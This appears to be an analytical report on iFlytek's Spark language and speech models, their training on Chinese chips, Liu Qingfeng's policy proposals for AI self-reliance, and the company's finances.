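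LLM Reference lists the X2.5 flagship's input price as 1.6 yuan per million tokens, or 0.24 yuan if they are in the cache. At a cache hit rate of 63 percent, the average input price would be 0.74 yuan per million tokens, and at 95.7 percent it would be 0.30 yuan, a fall of 60 percent. Output costs 6 yuan per million tokens at any hit rate, because the model must still compute every new token. This computation is one reason why a large drop in cache misses does not speed up the whole service by the same factor. Liu put the total gain in inference efficiency at 4.5 times, which also includes better distribution of work among chips.

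### On the device or in the cloud

The other way to save computing in the data centre is to run tasks on the user's device. In X2.6, a 4-billion-parameter model on the user's computer, car or robot routes each task according to the task's difficulty, the model's own ability and the sensitivity of the data. The small model can do the task itself, hand it to the flagship or share the work with it.

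In one demonstration, a user asked for a purchasing contract to be checked. The small model classified the task as needing the flagship model, replaced company names, staff names and bank details with placeholders, and showed the user the altered contract. Once the user approved it, the small model sent it to the flagship for review, then put the real details back into the finished document.

Jiemian reports Liu's claim that X2.6-4B can complete 41.9 percent of agent tasks on the device, against 12.8 percent for typical models, with a target of more than 60 percent. If the figures are right, iFlytek did well, but 58 percent of tasks would still need the data centre. The company also says that the small model correctly routes tasks to the device or the cloud 96.1 percent of the time. Sending an easy task to the cloud only wastes money, but keeping a hard one on the device can produce a bad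 answer that the user may not notice.

Simple commands are a safer use of the 1.7-billion-parameter X2.5. iFlytek reported that it carried out 90.3 percent of commands correctly on a smart-home test, in 0.85 seconds on average, according to Kuai Keji (快科技) in *科大讯飞星火X2.5-4B、1.7B开源* (2026).

### Speech, and chips from other suppliers

According to Jiemian, iFlytek has also adapted its training software to chips from two other Chinese designers, Cambricon's MLU590 and Hygon's BW1000. This could make it less dependent on Huawei. The article names no Spark model trained on Cambricon's chip. There is better evidence for Hygon's. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a new iFlytek speech model trained on Ascend 910B and Hygon BW1000 chips, but does not give each chip's share of the work.

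Spark-Audio 1.0 takes in speech or text and answers in text. An encoder with 0.65 billion parameters turns each second of sound into 50 sets of numbers. An adapter condenses these to 12.5 per second and passes them to a mixture-of-experts language model with 30 billion parameters, which uses about 3 billion of them per token. The encoder was trained on up to 13 million hours of audio, most of it without transcripts. The researchers hid parts of each recording and trained the encoder to predict code numbers for the missing parts rather than the sound itself. An existing speech recogniser helped to assign these codes. Because it had already been trained to turn speech into words, the codes reflected the content of the speech as well as its sound.

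On FLEURS, a public test of read sentences, the model got 1.88 percent of Chinese characters wrong, compared with 2.90 percent for the best of three rivals (two Qwen models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro). On iFlytek's own collection of 202 dialects, its error rate was 14.29 percent, compared with 19.79 percent for the best competitor. iFlytek has worked on speech technology since 1999.

Spark-Audio's results are more mixed on public tests than on the company's own. It had the lowest error rate in every in-house recognition test, but both Qwen models beat it on public recordings of meetings, for which iFlytek sells transcription products. In Chinese-to-English translation, it led its rivals by a wide margin in-house but came last on FLEURS, a public test. It got more than a third of the characters wrong in very noisy recordings, although its rivals did no better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge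 weaknesses in following instructions and in complex reasoning about sound. On MMAR, which tests such reasoning, the model scored 57.9 percent and Gemini scored 83.7 percent.

The paper is vague about the origin of the language model, which makes up nearly all of the system's parameters. Zhang and colleagues say only that it was already trained on a large body of text. They claim to have used domestic chips for every stage from the training of the audio encoder onwards, which does not include the language model's original training on text. Alibaba has published a Qwen model with the same dimensions, 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, and the researchers openly used a smaller Qwen model in their encoder tests. The matching size does not prove that the language model is Qwen, since iFlytek could have trained a model of that shape itself. But the researchers' statement that they trained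 Spark-Audio "entirely on domestic AI accelerators" is secure only for the training that taught the language model to process audio.

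## Liu Qingfeng's public case for self-reliance, 2023–2026

Liu Qingfeng wants China to train its AI models on Chinese chips, and as a deputy to the National People's Congress he can propose this to the government every spring. He was starting his fifth consecutive term when the Congress met in March 2023. A deputy can submit a proposal alone, while a formal bill needs thirty deputies or a whole delegation. The Congress sends each proposal to the ministry responsible, which must answer, usually within three months, but need not adopt it. Because nearly 3,000 deputies submit thousands of proposals a year, Liu's are good evidence of what he wants but not of what the government plans.

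### What Liu asked for

At the 2023 session, three months after ChatGPT's release, Liu focused on catching up. In an interview for China Securities Journal's *让行业享受AI红利 让每个人都有AI助手* (2023), he said that Chinese developers had released a string of large models but had not yet mastered the whole training sequence, from the first training on general text to the last stage, in which human ratings of answers steer the model. He wanted the state to invest in a public computing platform and a national data platform, and developers to build and run their models on Chinese storage, processors and operating systems. Without its own technology, he said, China would be putting up tall buildings in somebody else's yard. Two months before the first Spark, he said that iFlytek's own training and inference servers had begun to move to Chinese technology.

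In 2024 Liu proposed a national plan for artificial general intelligence. China Daily's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024) explains the term as AI that can do many different tasks, such as writing essays and checking programs for bugs, which ChatGPT could already do. The term usually means AI that matches people at almost everything. The plan would update one from 2017 and cover computing, data, evaluation standards, research, training of specialists, law and ethics. Liu set out nine measures in a document that iFlytek, rather than the Congress, sent to the press. They included five-year special projects for computing, data and algorithms, and work on multilingual models with countries in China's Belt and Road programme, according to Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024). Neither newspaper describes what Liu wanted an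 AI law to contain.

His requests became more specific in 2025. Ma (2025) reported in *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* that he asked for special funding for companies that design Chinese AI chips and companies that train language models on them. He also wanted state-owned enterprises to prioritize models developed on Chinese chips when they buy AI.

That year Liu also spoke about the tendency of language models to state invented facts with confidence. He warned that fabricated text spreads and reinforces itself. Reasoning models could make this worse because they present their errors in coherent arguments. According to Zhu's *The slippery slope*, Liu proposed a trusted, regularly updated database of sources, labels showing how credible information is, and routine removal of fabricated data.

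In 2023 Liu proposed that every primary-care clinic's software include AI warnings of misdiagnosis and wrong prescriptions, and that automated follow-up calls count towards family doctors' workload once the machine did them as well as a person. In 2026 he asked the government to include AI in the basic public health services it provides to everyone, with entry standards and continuous monitoring for the products. China Securities Journal's *AI将成为全民智能助手* (2026) also lists his proposals for a national programme on AI for rare diseases, AI teaching from school to adult education, and subsidies for computing and software to help one-person companies.

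### What became policy

Some of Liu's proposals resemble later government policy, but he can rarely be given much credit for it because of the timing. The premier announced the "AI Plus" initiative, a drive to spread AI through the economy, in his work report on 5 March 2024, the same day iFlytek sent out Liu's national plan. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed guidance on AI Plus, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) describes as a systematic push for AI use across society. Liu had asked for much the same, but the government had announced the initiative before any ministry could have responded to him.

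The rules on labelling AI-generated content are an even clearer case. The national labelling standard took effect on 1 September 2025, but it is dated 28 February, several days before that year's session opened. It also requires a mark showing that AI made the content, whereas Liu wanted a rating of whether the content was credible. Li Dongsheng, chairman of the electronics company TCL, did propose labels for AI content at the 2025 session. A reader who overlooked the standard's earlier date could mistake his proposal for a major influence on the September rules.

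Liu had asked that China's central state-owned enterprises favour models trained on Chinese chips in their purchasing. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, the head of the commission that oversees these enterprises, urged them more broadly to supply computing infrastructure and promote AI in other sectors. This partly matches Liu's request and could bring iFlytek business.

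### The argument for training on Chinese chips

Liu gave the fullest version of his argument to reporters after the X2.6 launch in October 2026, in Blue Whale News's *科大讯飞刘庆峰：国产算力的差距有望在未来两年拉平* (2026). Because a foreign government can cut off the supply of chips, he argued, a company that trains on Nvidia hardware and uses Chinese chips only to run the finished model could be left unable to train its next one. But Chinese chips are harder to train on, so most companies avoid doing it, and the training software stays poor, which gives the next company the same reason to avoid it. Liu concluded that somebody has to go first despite the difficulty, and that iFlytek should, as part of what he calls the national team.

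iFlytek had a cheaper course open to it. It could have built its school and hospital products on another company's model and left training to others. In a speech for the company's anniversary in June 2026, Liu refused to let it become only an application company.

The first step needs little proof for iFlytek, since the Entity List had already cut it off from advanced American chips. The second step is sound but more limited than it seems. If the supply of Nvidia chips stopped, a model trained on them would still work, and its owner could move it to Chinese chips and keep serving customers. But the owner could not train a successor as quickly. A rival could reasonably keep using Nvidia chips until it can no longer get them, and then switch.

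iFlytek's own history suggests what such a rival would be risking. Moving Spark's training to Huawei's chips took about a year, and even then, by Liu's account, a major version often took iFlytek four times as long as its competitors. A rival that switched late could lose a year or more. It would lose less if iFlytek and Huawei had already written the software and were willing to share it.

Liu's case for public money is strongest when it concerns shared training software. He says that he does not want iFlytek to be the only company training on Chinese chips, and that operator libraries and training methods for them are scarce because hardly anyone else contributes. If one company's work on this software helps every other user of the chips, that company will do less of it than the country needs, because it pays the whole cost and keeps only part of the benefit. This is a reason to fund software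 that everyone may use, but a much weaker reason to fund Spark or to tell state enterprises to buy it.

### iFlytek's interest in the outcome

Liu was asking the state to support things his company sells. According to China Daily's report on his proposals, he also said in 2025 that Spark was the only publicly downloadable language model not trained on Nvidia's chips. If he was right, no other developer of downloadable models would have qualified for the training subsidy he wanted. The purchasing preference would also have favoured iFlytek, although Huawei, which sells its own Pangu models, could have competed for both.

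Liu's health proposals are tied even more closely to the company's sales. He chairs iFlytek's medical subsidiary, Xunfei Healthcare, which sells diagnostic software to clinics and local health authorities. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) also shows that it led the drafting of two industry standards, including one for evaluating medical language models. In March 2026, Liu asked for official evaluation of medical AI. If regulators adopted the industry's method, they would judge Xunfei Healthcare's products by a test it had helped write. The company worked on the standards with more than 30 hospitals as well as government bodies, which somewhat reduces the risk that the test was made to fit one product.

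Liu may still be right about chips. iFlytek has been cut off from American chips, so it knows more than most companies about the effects of losing access to them. Unsurprisingly, it also wants financial help to deal with those effects.

His offer to foreign customers fits less easily with the argument. In China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), an interview published on 27 October, Liu presented iFlytek as a second option for AI developers around the world, partly because its system can train on Nvidia's platforms as well as Chinese ones. This need not contradict the claim that iFlytek trains Spark only on Chinese chips, because he may have been talking about customers who already own Nvidia hardware. But such customers would still depend on American chips, and would now also depend on a Chinese company for the model. A small country that can build neither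 chips nor models would gain something from having two possible suppliers, but not the independence that Liu demands for China.

### Could the gap close in two years?

Liu told reporters in October 2026 that Chinese chips were nearly two generations behind the world's best, with an especially large gap in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch the numbers it works on. He said the gap could close within two years. He cited the rapid progress of Chinese chips but gave no production plan or chip design in the interview to support the date. The forecast is ambitious because if foreign designers bring out one new generation in that time, Chinese designers will have to bring out three to catch up.

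The number of chips matters as well as their quality. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy for data centres, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips do less work for the same electricity.

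At 7 percent of Colossus 2's November 2026 capacity, the Huawei site would have to grow about fourteenfold to match that level. Doing so in two years would mean almost quadrupling its capacity each year. To catch up in the same time if Colossus 2 doubled every year, it would have to grow more than sevenfold a year.

Liu's forecast was probably about chip performance, so a comparison of two data centres cannot refute it. But the comparison does show that even if Huawei made a chip as good as Nvidia's best, most of the gap would remain until Huawei could also make it in far larger numbers. iFlytek might benefit sooner than the country as a whole, since it does not need the world's largest data centre to train a model of Spark's size.

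Liu accepts much of this. He told China Daily that the United States leads in computing infrastructure and in pushing models to their limits. Gao Wen, a fellow deputy who directs Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, had similarly said in March that the United States does deeper work on base models and theory, while China is better at engineering and applications.

Liu's main answer to the shortage of computing is to need less of it. He expects about 60 percent of uses to run entirely on the user's device, another 30 percent to be split between device and data centre, and the remaining 10 percent to use the large model alone. He says Chinese chips are good enough to train the small models, so iFlytek can compete with anyone in that area. But in the same interview he said that a company needs a capable large model to train a good small one. The shortage of computing therefore still limits the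 small models indirectly.

He also hopes that more companies will join in and share the work, and that the state will keep them from wasting billions of yuan duplicating each other's efforts. Both could happen if the companies shared software and only a few trained very large models, but rivals would have to agree on who gives up training them. Finally, he hopes quantum computing will make training at least ten thousand times faster, but that prospect is too remote to help with a two-year forecast.

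### Customers, by the company's count

When reporters ask why anyone abroad would choose iFlytek over stronger American models, Liu points to the company's customers in China. He told China Daily that iFlytek built about 70 percent of the country's demonstration zones for AI in education, and that it works in more than 20 of the 25 schools that Beijing selected in 2025 to try out AI. He claimed over 80 percent of the AI models in China's energy sector and the largest share of the market among central state-owned enterprises. He also claimed 600,000 developers abroad. These are all company claims, and the interview does not define the markets, so an 80 percent share of "AI models" could refer to contracts, installations or money.

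Liu said that AI helps doctors in 800 counties and districts and that more than 90 percent of the applications there are iFlytek's. In a stock exchange filing, Xunfei Healthcare reports customers in 828 counties and districts, with over 77,000 primary-care institutions and more than 700 larger hospitals. The similar totals suggest that Liu calculated iFlytek's share only within the places where it already sells. If so, a figure above 90 percent is unsurprising and does not show iFlytek's share across China's roughly 2,800 counties and districts.

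### What self-reliance costs

iFlytek's accounts for the first nine months of 2026 show a company that is growing slowly and spending heavily. Revenue rose 7 percent to 18.2 billion yuan. The company made a net profit of 22 million yuan, its first for that part of the year since 2023 or earlier, as Phoenix's *3年来第一次，科大讯飞前三季度净利同比扭亏！* (凤凰网, 2026) noted in its headline. Without one-off items it lost 763 million, more than in the same months of 2025.

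The one-off items explain the difference. Lü (吕, 2026) reports in *科大讯飞Q3营收增长接近8%，高研发投入下扣非仍亏损* that they included 471 million yuan of government grants and 370 million yuan of gains on financial holdings, and that iFlytek attributed the gains mainly to two portfolio companies going public. The grants equalled about an eighth of iFlytek's research expenses, which rose by a fifth to 3.85 billion yuan.

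iFlytek earns much of its profit in the last quarter, so its nine-month figures look weaker than its full-year results. In 2025 it lost 67 million yuan in the first nine months but finished the year with a profit of 839 million, so it must have earned about 900 million in the fourth quarter. Analysts at Haitong Securities forecast a profit of 1.03 billion yuan for 2026, which would require a slightly better fourth quarter than in 2025.

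iFlytek itself connects the losses with its choice of chips. In the third quarter it spent over 1.7 billion yuan on research, more than a quarter of its revenue and nearly 400 million more than a year earlier. Its result without one-off items worsened by about 150 million. The company's explanation, in Yicai's *科大讯飞：前三季度净利润2188.72万元 同比增长132.83%* (第一财经, 2026), is that it kept up high research spending on its "independent and controllable" path. That spending covers everything iFlytek develops, so the extra cost of using Chinese chips must be smaller, by an amount that outsiders cannot work out from these totals.

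Customers also pay slowly. At the end of September they owed iFlytek 17.8 billion yuan, almost as much as its sales for the first nine months of the year. Liu says the company now puts off government work when payment is uncertain or delivery is expensive. Revenue from government work fell 2.4 percent in the third quarter as iFlytek cut back its "smart city" projects, while its education and health businesses each grew more than 20 percent.

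It is unclear how much of this money Spark brings in, since neither Lü nor Yicai gives a revenue figure for the models. Lü concludes that iFlytek's recovery still depends on turning Spark into sales. Some partial evidence comes from Xunfei Healthcare, whose products rely on a medical version of Spark. Its revenue grew 49 percent to 446 million yuan in the first half of 2026, and its loss shrank from 82 million to 48 million yuan, but its revenue was less than 4 percent of iFlytek's in the same period. In June iFlytek also founded Ciyuan Xinghuo (词元星火, roughly "Token Spark"), the subsidiary that published the small X2.5 models. The name suggests that iFlytek hopes to earn more by charging for each token its models process.

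When the third-quarter results came out, the shares stood at 36.12 yuan, nearly a fifth below the price the state's AI fund and the other buyers had paid in April.

### What Liu and iFlytek say about safety

Liu mostly uses "safety" to mean security of supply and data privacy. For example, he argues for small models on the user's device partly because they keep business secrets out of the data centre. The reports of his proposals in China Securities Journal and by Zhu cover false output, privacy and medical errors, but not how to keep control of very capable models or test them for dangerous abilities.

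When reporters raised warnings about advanced AI in October 2026, Liu said that unemployment was more urgent than models escaping human control. He estimated that within five to ten years at most, 10 to 20 percent of people could do all the work that society needs. He said governments should therefore work out how to protect people whom AI replaces, create new kinds of work and rethink what work is for. The interview includes no calculation to support the estimate. His March proposals for AI courses and help for one-person companies look very modest if he believes it.

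iFlytek is developing digital watermarks to show whether a text or video is authentic, according to China IPR, an intellectual property website run by the commerce ministry.

Xunfei Healthcare reports that its medical model scored 98.9 on MedBench, a test run by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that includes medical safety and ethics, and ranked first in a comparison by the market research firm IDC. It also reports top marks from a testing centre in Shanghai for tasks such as explaining check-up results. The company says that in most settings its model agrees with doctors' diagnoses up to 95 percent of the time, and that the system sends difficult cases to a senior doctor. The 95 percent figure is a maximum, and a doctor who sees the software's suggestion first may be more inclined to agree with it. These assessments are relevant to whether a clinic can trust the model's advice,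 but they do not cover the agents that iFlytek now sells for coding and office work, which can act on a user's files without a doctor to check them.
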